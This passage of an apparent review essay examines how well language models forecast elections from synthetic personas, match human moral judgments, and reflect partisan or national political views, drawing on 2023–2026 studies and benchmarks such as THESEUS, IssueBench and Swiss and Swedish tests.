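The most informative public test so far comes from Verasight, the survey company behind THESEUS. Morris, Leff and Enns extended THESEUS from the national level to the states and froze its forecasts five weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. They began with a table of 21 million combinations of traits and places, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They drew 1,000 personas from this table for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

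The team compared the forecasts and the same day's polling averages with the winning margins. It used root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. This error combines the average lean toward one party with the remaining scatter from race to race.

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{lean}^2 + \text{scatter}^2$$

The scatter in the table follows from the two figures above it.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
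|---|---|---|
| Error on the margin (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Scatter after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did better on every measure, but there were only 14 races, and their errors are related. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's greater lean toward Republicans, and that lean depends on how one national election turned out. According to Morris (2026), in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, Senate polls typically miss by 3.7 points in the same direction across the country, plus some noise in each state. If Republicans had done about 7 points better on the margin everywhere, the polls would have been about 3.5 points too Democratic, an ordinary miss, and the simulation would have tied with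 them. The scatter is therefore the safer comparison, and the polls' advantage there is about one point.

The simulation may have leaned Republican because Verasight adjusted its personas to fit the 2024 election, which Trump won. The Democrats then gained nine Senate seats. The simulation's worst errors were among young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. A past vote or party label reveals little about these people, whom a campaign would most want to understand.

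Verasight took the subgroup figures from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation mostly got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small, as THESEUS had done with the parties. Verasight advertises that it supplied data to The Voter Poll by SSRS, which appears to be the same survey, so the simulation may have been compared partly with Verasight's own interviews. The Senate margins come from preliminary returns that The New York Times reported on November 5, and late ballots could change the errors slightly.

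Verasight has an interest in human polls doing better than simulations. After the election, it publicized that national polls using its data had come within about 2 points of the House popular vote, while the polling averages had missed by more than 4. Nobody could adjust the forecast after it was frozen, but Verasight may not have built as strong a simulation as a vendor would have.

Human polls also vary widely in accuracy. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared final polls in six toss-up Senate races. The New York Times/Siena poll missed the margin by 2.1 points on average and Emerson by 7.2, though Emerson had polled only four of the six. These polls came weeks after Verasight's forecast, so their errors aren't directly comparable with its 8.3 points. But a simulation that matched the polling average would still have done much worse than the best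 pollster.

The same system also answered questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results had not yet been published. Once they are, comparing them with the system's answers will test its predictions of opinions as well as votes.

### The House and the European Parliament

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group at the University of Amsterdam and Oxford, simulated the 2026 House elections and erred in the other direction. The American Political Science Association's website announced the study in November. The researchers gave personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news, then led them through the mental steps people are thought to take when answering a survey. A statistical model turned the answers into estimates for the nation and each district. In the simulation, the Democrats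 led by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

Jonaitis and colleagues point out that, compared with using demographics alone, their additions to the personas moved the estimates toward the Democrats and thus toward the polls. But the additions moved the estimate past the polls, leaving it 10 points more favorable to the Democrats. Personas that formed their judgments from news favored the Democrats more than those without news, though this difference was very uncertain.

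The polling average was itself wrong by more than 4 points. If it understated support for the Democrats, as the Senate polls did, they probably won the House vote by about 13 points. In that case the simulation was off by around 6 points, which would still make it less accurate than the polls.

Simulations of American voters in the same election year leaned Republican in one study and Democratic in another, so no standard correction for "AI bias" would have improved both.

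Two of the researchers had reported better results with a method based on real people. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) used a language model to read social media users' posts and estimate how they would vote. The first estimates, published three weeks before the election, were broadly in line with those of ordinary pollsters. This agreement doesn't show that either set of estimates was right, but a model that reads new posts can at least detect changes in opinion.

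European elections are a harder test. Von der Heyde and colleagues had language models predict votes in the 2024 European Parliament election. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarizes their findings: prompts that contained only demographics gave poor predictions, and the quality varied between countries and languages. The same paper notes that nearly all simulations of elections concern the American two-party system, where a model that correctly guesses a voter's ideology can usually predict the vote. In a country with several parties on each side, the model must also choose among those parties, and it may have read little about the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their procedure on elections with more than two main parties.

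### Accurate totals from inaccurate groups

Errors in different groups can cancel out and produce an accurate forecast, just as they can produce an accurate overall result. Yu and colleagues compared their 2020 simulation with Pew's survey of actual voters. Men preferred Trump by 2 points in the survey and by 47.6 points in the simulation. For the totals to be nearly right, other simulated voters, presumably women, must have been far too Democratic. Errors by race, age and education followed a similar pattern.

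The simulated voters also followed ideology too closely. The researchers measured how well a person's position on a liberal–conservative scale predicts their vote, using a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.44 for real respondents and 0.91 for the simulated voters of 2020. The procedure encourages this by assigning each persona an ideology and instructing the model to vote accordingly. This step improved the forecast the most, but it may have made the individual voters less realistic.

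Someone who only wants to know who will win can ignore such errors. But a campaign that used the same simulation to decide how to talk to men would have relied on an estimate of the gap that was more than twenty times too large.

Election returns can't directly settle a claim about a group, because the ballot is secret. Officials publish vote totals by state, county and precinct, but not for groups such as men, young people or independents. Those figures come from surveys such as Pew's and the CNN Voter Poll, which have sampling error and difficulty reaching people. Testing whether simulated conservatives vote like real ones therefore requires the official count for the total and a good survey for the group.

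## Tests of moral judgment

Moral judgments have no equivalent of official vote counts, so researchers have to collect their own reference data. They usually describe an act in a sentence or two and ask people how right or wrong it is. The best-known claim that a model matches such ratings dates from 2023. Another team retested it in 2025, and the original study's lead author published a reply with new colleagues in 2026.

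### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's on 464 scenarios from five earlier studies. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, and the scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The researchers gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples before it rated the 464. Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95.

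The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings stayed above 0.93 for each gender and age group in one of the five datasets. But the model apparently gave one set of ratings for everyone, and when groups largely agree, ratings that match one group will match the others too. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model can represent the moral views of men or older people in particular.

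Dillion and colleagues called their finding "just one anecdote" and wrote that a language model can act as only a single participant, because it tends to collapse many people's judgments into one. They also described cases where GPT-3.5 went wrong. It did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, although people did, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95% with human ones", which is easy to misread as agreement in 95% of cases.

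A model could also score well because it has memorized published scenarios. *How are those AI participants doing anyway?* checked for this by looking at how GPT-3.5 completed the beginning of a text. This kind of check can detect a scenario memorized word for word, but it can't show whether the model responds to the meaning of a sentence or only to its type.

### Thirty reworded scenarios

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested that second possibility in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions, and had four models rate both sets ten times. The people and models got the same instructions, which warned that some acts would seem bizarre and that these were not errors.

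Two of the pairs show the problem clearly:

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the beard off a local elder to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut the beard off a local elder to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Worked on a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

All four models matched people almost perfectly on the original wording but did much worse on the new wording. The last column gives the average change in rating between the two versions of a scenario.

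| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

After rewording, the average human rating crossed zero for 8 of the 30 scenarios, reversing the verdict, and moved toward the middle for the other 22. GPT-4o-mini's rating never crossed zero.

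Centaur's result is the most surprising, because its developers built it to imitate people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments and said the resulting model could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". On these moral items, it did only about as well as the original Llama model.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning, and that psychologists shouldn't use them as participants. The first conclusion fits the two GPT models well, but is a weaker fit for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings moved more than half as far as people's did.

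### The reply

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, object that many of the new sentences, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", made little sense to people either. Participants rated the reworded scenarios as more confusing than the originals (averages of 2.70 and 1.45) and disagreed more about them. If people can't tell what a sentence describes, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model.

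The team then reworded the scenarios to create 72 new ones, changing how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was, or whether the act was intentional. It tested GPT-5, two older GPT models and the open model Qwen-3-32B against ratings from 727 Americans. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones.

On the 30 pairs from the earlier study, the models' errors were still 1.08 points larger for the reworded version. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points. Adjusting for disagreement among people as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs, the estimate is very imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the full original gap. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that models may simply do worse on harder cases.

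Confusion probably explains part of the drop. It can't explain the result for the prisoner example, because a campaign to free rightfully convicted people is strange but clear. The 2026 rewordings may also have been easier for a model. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues had suggested that models might easily detect an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim, and the rewordings varied much the same features. The two studies are compatible if models can judge a clearly described new act but sometimes miss a single word that changes whether an act is right or wrong.

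GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in this exchange, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models released in 2026. A repeat would cost little but would need new pairs, because Schröder and colleagues published all 60 sentences with the human ratings, and newer models may have been trained on them. GPT-5 could help screen the new pairs, since its predictions of which scenarios people would find confusing correlated at 0.81 with people's answers.

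### What a high correlation can hide

The 30 original scenarios were an easy test because people rated every one clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.96 and 2.40. Giving 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have produced a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages, the same as three of the four models achieved. The 464 scenarios from 2023 included milder acts, so a correlation of 0.95 there probably required distinguishing degrees of good and bad.

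As with the digital twins, a high correlation can also hide wrong levels, here in an invented example:

| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a stranger's life | 2 | 4 |
| Returns a lost wallet | 1 | 2 |
| Breaks a promise | −1 | −2 |
| Steals from a friend | −2 | −4 |

The correlation is 1, but the model's ratings are off by an average of 1.5 points, and it rates everything as twice as good or bad as people do.

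A high overall correlation can also hide failures on new cases. Suppose that people rate 20 familiar acts at 3 and another 20 at −3, and the model gives the same ratings. A tester then adds one new good act and one new bad act, and the model gets both backwards. The correlation across all 42 acts is still 0.90.

A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ clearly from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes a study led by Matthew Grizzard in which two OpenAI models rated 60 situations and 940 people supplied the human averages. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. In the 2026 reply, GPT-5 had the highest correlation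 with people, 0.97, but its average squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B.

A model can also reach a verdict similar to people's for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people rated the physician's character and motives. The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with people's at 0.75 to 0.95, but each correlation is based on only four pairs of averages. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the silent physician at 4.09 and the one who went to the newspaper at 4.08.

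The models and people differed more on the physician's motives. People in the smaller human sample thought the physician was equally eager to help others whether he or she reported the fraud or stayed silent. All five models rated the physician who reported it as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also suspected more hostility toward colleagues when the physician reported the fraud, which the models mostly missed. A hospital that used these models to predict how its staff would see a whistleblower would correctly expect approval but underestimate suspicion.

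These weaknesses matter beyond the studies described here. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations mainly test whether a model's verdicts match people's on carefully chosen scenarios.

### How people imagine partisans' morals

None of these tests asked a model to judge as a member of a political group. Researchers who do ask this often use moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek developed to explain moral disagreement between liberals and conservatives. It holds that moral judgments come from several distinct intuitions. Care and fairness concern the treatment of individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity bind people into groups. In surveys, liberals give more weight to care and fairness, and conservatives to loyalty, authority and purity. Some later versions add liberty.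 Others split fairness into equality and proportionality, as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes. A rival theory reduces most moral judgment to perceived harm. Its proponents include Kurt Gray, a co-author of the 2023 and 2026 studies.

People exaggerate these political differences. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 2,212 Americans a questionnaire about the five foundations. Participants answered some versions as themselves and others as a "typical liberal" or "typical conservative" would. The table shows liberals' average score minus conservatives' for how relevant each concern is to deciding what is right, on a six-point scale.

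| Foundation | Real difference | Difference people imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Loyalty | −0.12 | −0.59 |
| Authority | −0.44 | −1.05 |
| Purity | −0.69 | −1.32 |

Participants guessed the direction of every difference correctly, but the differences they imagined were roughly two to five times as large as the real ones. They exaggerated the views of their own side as well as the other, and liberals were the least accurate about both. Because the participants were visitors to a research website and more than half were liberal, the researchers also compared the guesses with a nationally representative survey.

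### Whether models exaggerate in the same way

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked whether models share this habit. They had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, predict the positions of Democrats and Republicans. The reference data were ten questions from the American National Election Studies and the moral foundations answers of 919 people. One of their measures, $\gamma$, expresses the exaggeration as a fraction of the real gap between the parties:

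$$\text{predicted} = \text{actual} + \gamma \times (\text{actual} - \text{other party's actual})$$

A $\gamma$ of zero means no exaggeration. If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for both parties puts Republicans at 6 and Democrats at 2, which doubles the gap.

On the election survey, the models' exaggeration averaged between 0.59 and 1.66, compared with 0.44 for people who guessed the parties' positions. Survey respondents placed themselves on each issue, but the prediction question was about the *party's* position. A party can take a more extreme position than its supporters, so some of the measured exaggeration may be correct. The comparison between models and people still holds because both answered the same prediction question.

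The models exaggerated party differences less on moral foundations. Five of them averaged between 0.02 and 0.90, and the smallest, Llama 3 8B, averaged −0.33, so it made the parties too similar. The exaggeration for Republicans was strongest on loyalty and authority. The same model could be very wrong about partisans' policy positions and much closer on their moral concerns. Simulated surveys are similarly uneven, exaggerating some group differences and understating others.

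Jeoung and colleagues had no human guesses for the moral questionnaire, so they couldn't say whether models stereotype partisans' morals more than people do. For a rough comparison, applying the formula to all ten scales in the 2012 data gives people a median $\gamma$ of about 0.95 for conservatives and 0.15 for liberals. By this measure the models' moral stereotypes look no worse than people's, though the two studies used different samples, and one compared parties while the other compared ideologies.

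Warning the models about stereotypes, or asking them for reasons, usually made their predictions rely less on each party's most distinctive answers. The best method varied with the model and the questionnaire. A less stereotyped answer isn't necessarily more accurate, so a vendor who adds such a warning still has to check the results against real partisans' answers.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 personas and had them judge 131 everyday dilemmas. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal ones to care and fairness, as the theory predicts. The personas were therefore recognizable, but the study had no answers from real liberals and conservatives to the same dilemmas, so it can't show whether the differences were realistic in size.

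Models also have moral leanings when nobody assigns them a role, which bears on the reflection claim. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared 21 models with a representative American sample on 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing. On average, the models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. Kirgis reads this as a liberal slant. The direction of the differences fits that reading, but the study compared the models with the average American, so it doesn't show that their ratings are closest to those of liberals.

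National groups seem harder to predict than the average American. In their 2026 reply, Dillion and colleagues also had two models estimate average answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3, compared with over 0.9 for the American scenarios. The questions were also more contested, which probably contributed to the drop. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a separate study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

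### Delphi and the judgments of a crowd

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit where two of the 2023 study's authors also worked, put a system called Delphi online in October 2021. A user typed in an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong". Its developers had trained it directly on about 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, largely from crowd workers, and reported that human raters accepted about 92% of its verdicts. According to Schröder and colleagues, the developers reported in a later paper that Delphi substantially outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and adjusted to subtle differences in context.

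Crowd workers are not a random sample of any public, so agreement with them is weak evidence of what Americans, let alone people in general, believe. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires in 2022 and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups that had labeled its training data. Delphi's developers acknowledged that it had inherited biases and cultural limits from that data, and recommended combining such models with systems that use explicitly stated moral principles.

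Members of the public also found that adding the words "if it makes everybody happy" could get Delphi to approve of genocide. GPT-4o-mini later made the opposite mistake when it failed to change its verdict after one word turned a just campaign into a dubious one. A good set of reworded scenarios should therefore include both changes that ought to alter the verdict and changes that ought not to.

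It is also unclear how Delphi compares with general models. Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 outperformed Delphi on their scenarios, but Delphi's developers reported that Delphi outperformed GPT-4, a more advanced model, on their own scenarios. Rating an act on a continuous scale is a different task from giving a short verdict, and each result depends on the items and the people who judged them.

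### Advice that people rate highly

Other research tests whether people like a model's moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with a professional ethicist's. The Decoder reported that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the ethicist's, and about as nuanced.

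Style may account for some of this. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than the ethicist. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing which came from GPT-4, and they rated the model's higher. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to that study, attributes the higher ratings to stylistic language and points out that the human texts came from university undergraduates and that there were only ten pairs.

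Even if style played no part, high ratings for advice would not support a simulation claim. Suppose a model advises someone not to report a colleague's petty theft, and 80% of conservatives rate the advice as thoughtful. Most of them might still have reported the colleague. To find out whether the model can predict conservatives' judgment, a tester would have to ask it what share of them would report the theft, then ask conservatives who hadn't read the advice whether they would report it.

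## Whose views a model's own answers resemble

When someone asks a chatbot whether taxes on the rich should rise, without assigning it a role, the answer will be closer to some people's views than to others'. People call chatbots left-wing or right-wing on this basis. The hardest part of testing such a reflection claim is determining the model's answers, because they change with how the tester asks.

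### The first benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for this research. In OpinionQA, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from Pew's American panel and recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer letter. They compared these probabilities with the answers of groups defined by party, income, religion and other traits. For a question with $K$ ordered options, the score was

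$$1-\frac{W}{K-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Identical answers score 1, and answers at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

Scores on this scale tend to look high. If a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four options, a model that gives every option 25% still scores 0.83. The ranking of groups is therefore more informative than the score itself, but a model can be closest to liberals and still be far from every group.

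The answers of models that had only learned to predict text were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. Training on human ratings moved the answers toward those of liberals and people with higher incomes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common explanation, that the people who rate answers during training pass on their own preferences.

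GlobalOpinionQA, by Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, made the same kind of comparison between countries, using the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The model's answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, according to a summary in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026). Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

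The models in both benchmarks are long out of date. The method is still in use, and so is the main objection to it.

### What a forced choice leaves out

In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues argued that a forced multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model writes when it can answer freely. They found that models often took one stance when picking from a list and another in free text. Results on the Political Compass, a popular online test, also swung when they reworded the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues add that a questionnaire can't record a refusal. A model that would tell a real user it has no opinion on abortion still has to pick an option, and the tester counts that pick as its view.

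Debevc and colleagues measured how much the test set-up affects models' answers. They gave the Political Compass test to eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other features. On average, most models scored in the left-wing, socially liberal quarter of the chart, but changing the instructions, the language or the answer format shifted their scores substantially.

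With the same study's method, a model that answers at random or always picks the first option ends up at the exact center of the chart, so a central position doesn't by itself show that a model is moderate. The smallest models landed near the center, most likely because they barely responded to the content of the questions.

Questionnaires let us compare a model's answers with people's, because people have answered them too. Pollsters have asked Republicans about immigration for decades, but nobody has a representative sample of Republicans' replies to "write me a blog post about immigration". Questionnaires may also be good enough for ranking models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%.

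The best direct evidence on this dispute comes from *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which put matched political questions to seven open models in multiple-choice and free-text formats. Scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 71% of cases. A model's multiple-choice answer therefore partly predicts what it will write, but in the other 29% of cases the text takes the opposite side or no side.

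### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Barmettler, an independent researcher, compared two ways of asking that both have human reference data. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates they agree with. Its 75 questions come with arguments for and against, and the answers run from yes (100) through "rather yes" (75) and "rather no" (25) to no (0). Barmettler put them to 72 models in German, kept the 66 that answered enough of them and scored 67 questions, leaving out eight about budgets. The reference data were the answers of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. Agreement with a party was

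$$100\left(1-\frac{\text{average squared difference}}{100^2}\right)$$

The second instrument was a set of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models read text from the official voter booklets and had to answer yes or no. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. In the main condition, the models read a short summary in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in that condition, so the main results cover the other eight models.

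| | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between agreement and how far right a party is | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with the Centre party | +4 points | −22 points |
| Party most models agreed with most | On the left | In the center |

The figures are for the eight models that took both tests. On the questionnaire, agreement generally fell from left to right, as earlier studies would predict. It was highest for the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, although many of the 66 models agreed most with the moderate Green Liberals. On the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower, and five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its direction on the referendums, but eight models are too few to rule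 out a connection.

The questionnaire result was less left-wing than it looks. If the score averages over individual legislators, as the paper's description suggests, it penalizes every party whose members disagree with each other. For a model's answer $a$ and members' answers $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$,

$$\text{average of }(a-x_i)^2=(a-\bar{x})^2+\text{variance of }x_i$$

Two members of the same party scored 88.6 against each other on average, so variance within a typical party lowers its score by about 6 points. The Social Democrats lead the Centre by only 4 points, which could come partly from greater party unity. Barmettler's map of the legislators, which reduces their answers to two dimensions, puts the average model nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. The 6-point reduction disappears on referendums, where each party makes a single recommendation, but it is far too small to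 explain a 37-point drop.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but resist concrete changes. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that tends to vote no will look centrist or conservative. If a left-wing party recommends yes on 60% of votes and a conservative party on 40%, a model that always votes no agrees with the left-wing party 40% of the time and the conservative party 60% of the time, whatever the proposals are about.

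Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which roughly fits a general aversion to change. But the other six models voted yes on 45% to 65%, so such an aversion can't be the reason they looked centrist.

The models' answers could reflect memory of the results. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referendums, most of which took place before its training ended. Remembering results would affect which party a model agrees with if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, as they tend to be in Switzerland, though Barmettler argues that it wouldn't determine this. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but for two of the models that check covered only eight referendums.

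The two instruments also covered different proposals, and the questionnaire isn't especially abstract, since one of its questions is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. To show that concreteness changes the answer, a tester would have to ask about the same proposals in both formats. The study does establish that a left-wing score on one instrument doesn't guarantee a left-wing score on another.

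Some models' answers depended on the language of the question. Barmettler presented each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on only half. Llama 4 Maverick approved 94% of the proposals in Italian and no more than 65% in any other language. Mistral approved 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. These differences didn't match those between German- and French-speaking voters, so a model's answers in French aren't necessarily closer to the views of French-speaking Swiss voters.

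### Essays, posts and speeches

People ask chatbots for help with writing far more often than they give them questionnaires, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from real requests. They collected 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from logs of chatbot conversations, then combined them in neutral, positive and negative versions to make about 2.5 million prompts. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the replies into five stances, from "only pro" to "only con", or marked them as refusals.

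The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 with a sample of 1,000 templates. Given neutral prompts, each model took one stance in at least half of its replies on at least 70% of the issues. That stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini consistently favored or opposed 111 of the 212 issues, including some, such as racial discrimination and domestic violence, that hardly anyone would want a model to treat neutrally. The researchers compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all eight were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This is good evidence for the claim that models' own answers reflect left-leaning views, because the tasks are realistic, but it covers only 20 issues and models that are now two years old.

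Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 templates and three framings, and collected 148,302 Swedish texts from six models. They scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it) and averaged the scores from the neutral prompts for each issue. Party positions on 97 of the proposals came from Swedish voter guides. They measured the distance between a model and a party as the average gap on this scale.

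The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were nominally closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology, which led the study, announced it under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The test doesn't establish that, because failing to find a difference between parties doesn't prove that a model is in the middle.

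Another problem with the distance measure is that a party could never be neutral on an issue, because the guides coded every party position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, between 1 and 2. It would seem closest to whichever party most often held mild views. GPT wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues, so the ranking of parties by distance from GPT is weak evidence of any political direction.

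The "neutral" prompts were also sometimes one-sided. One example in the paper asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model mainly opposed any of the 107 proposals under these prompts. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), though these proposals point in opposite political directions. The prompts probably produced much of this support.

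Grok 4.3 still stood out because it went in the conservative direction on both proposals (−0.46 and +1.92). It was also more favorable than the others to banning burqas in public and to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants. These differences between models are more trustworthy than the distances to parties because all six models received the same prompts. A model also scored these answers, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones.

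*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, August 2026) tested whether the way researchers build prompts changes the result. The study covered three policy issues and three wars. It built one set of prompts by inserting fixed phrases into templates, and had another model write a second set using real requests as examples. Human judges thought the AI-written prompts were about as likely as real ones to have come from a person, and the templated prompts less likely.

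On a scale that runs two points in each direction from neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's replies to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts came from templates and 0.07 when an AI wrote them. When the prompts asked for information about climate change, its replies leaned toward urgent action by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with AI-written prompts. The template phrase, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", already implies that a response is needed. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

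The result shows that two careful researchers could test the same model on the same topics in the same month and disagree about whether it leans to one side. It doesn't show that the AI-written prompts gave the true answer. Nor does it show that IssueBench's own figures are wrong by a similar amount, because Chalkidis wrote new phrases for the templates.

Having people rate a model's answers avoids the need for another model to score them. In a study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. These ratings measure how readers perceive an answer's slant, not whose views it matches. An answer can sound left-wing to most Americans and still be more moderate than most Democrats' views.

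One of the study's co-authors reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that readers rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. A year later, Grok was the conservative outlier in the Swedish study. The tests differ in country, language and method, so changes in the model may not explain the whole difference, but any claim about Grok should name the version.

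### The user's side of the conversation

In all of these tests, the model had no information about the person asking, but real users reveal their politics through the words they choose. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models about ten topics in American, British and Australian politics, varying the terms in the question, the assumptions built into it and the information about the user in the prompt.

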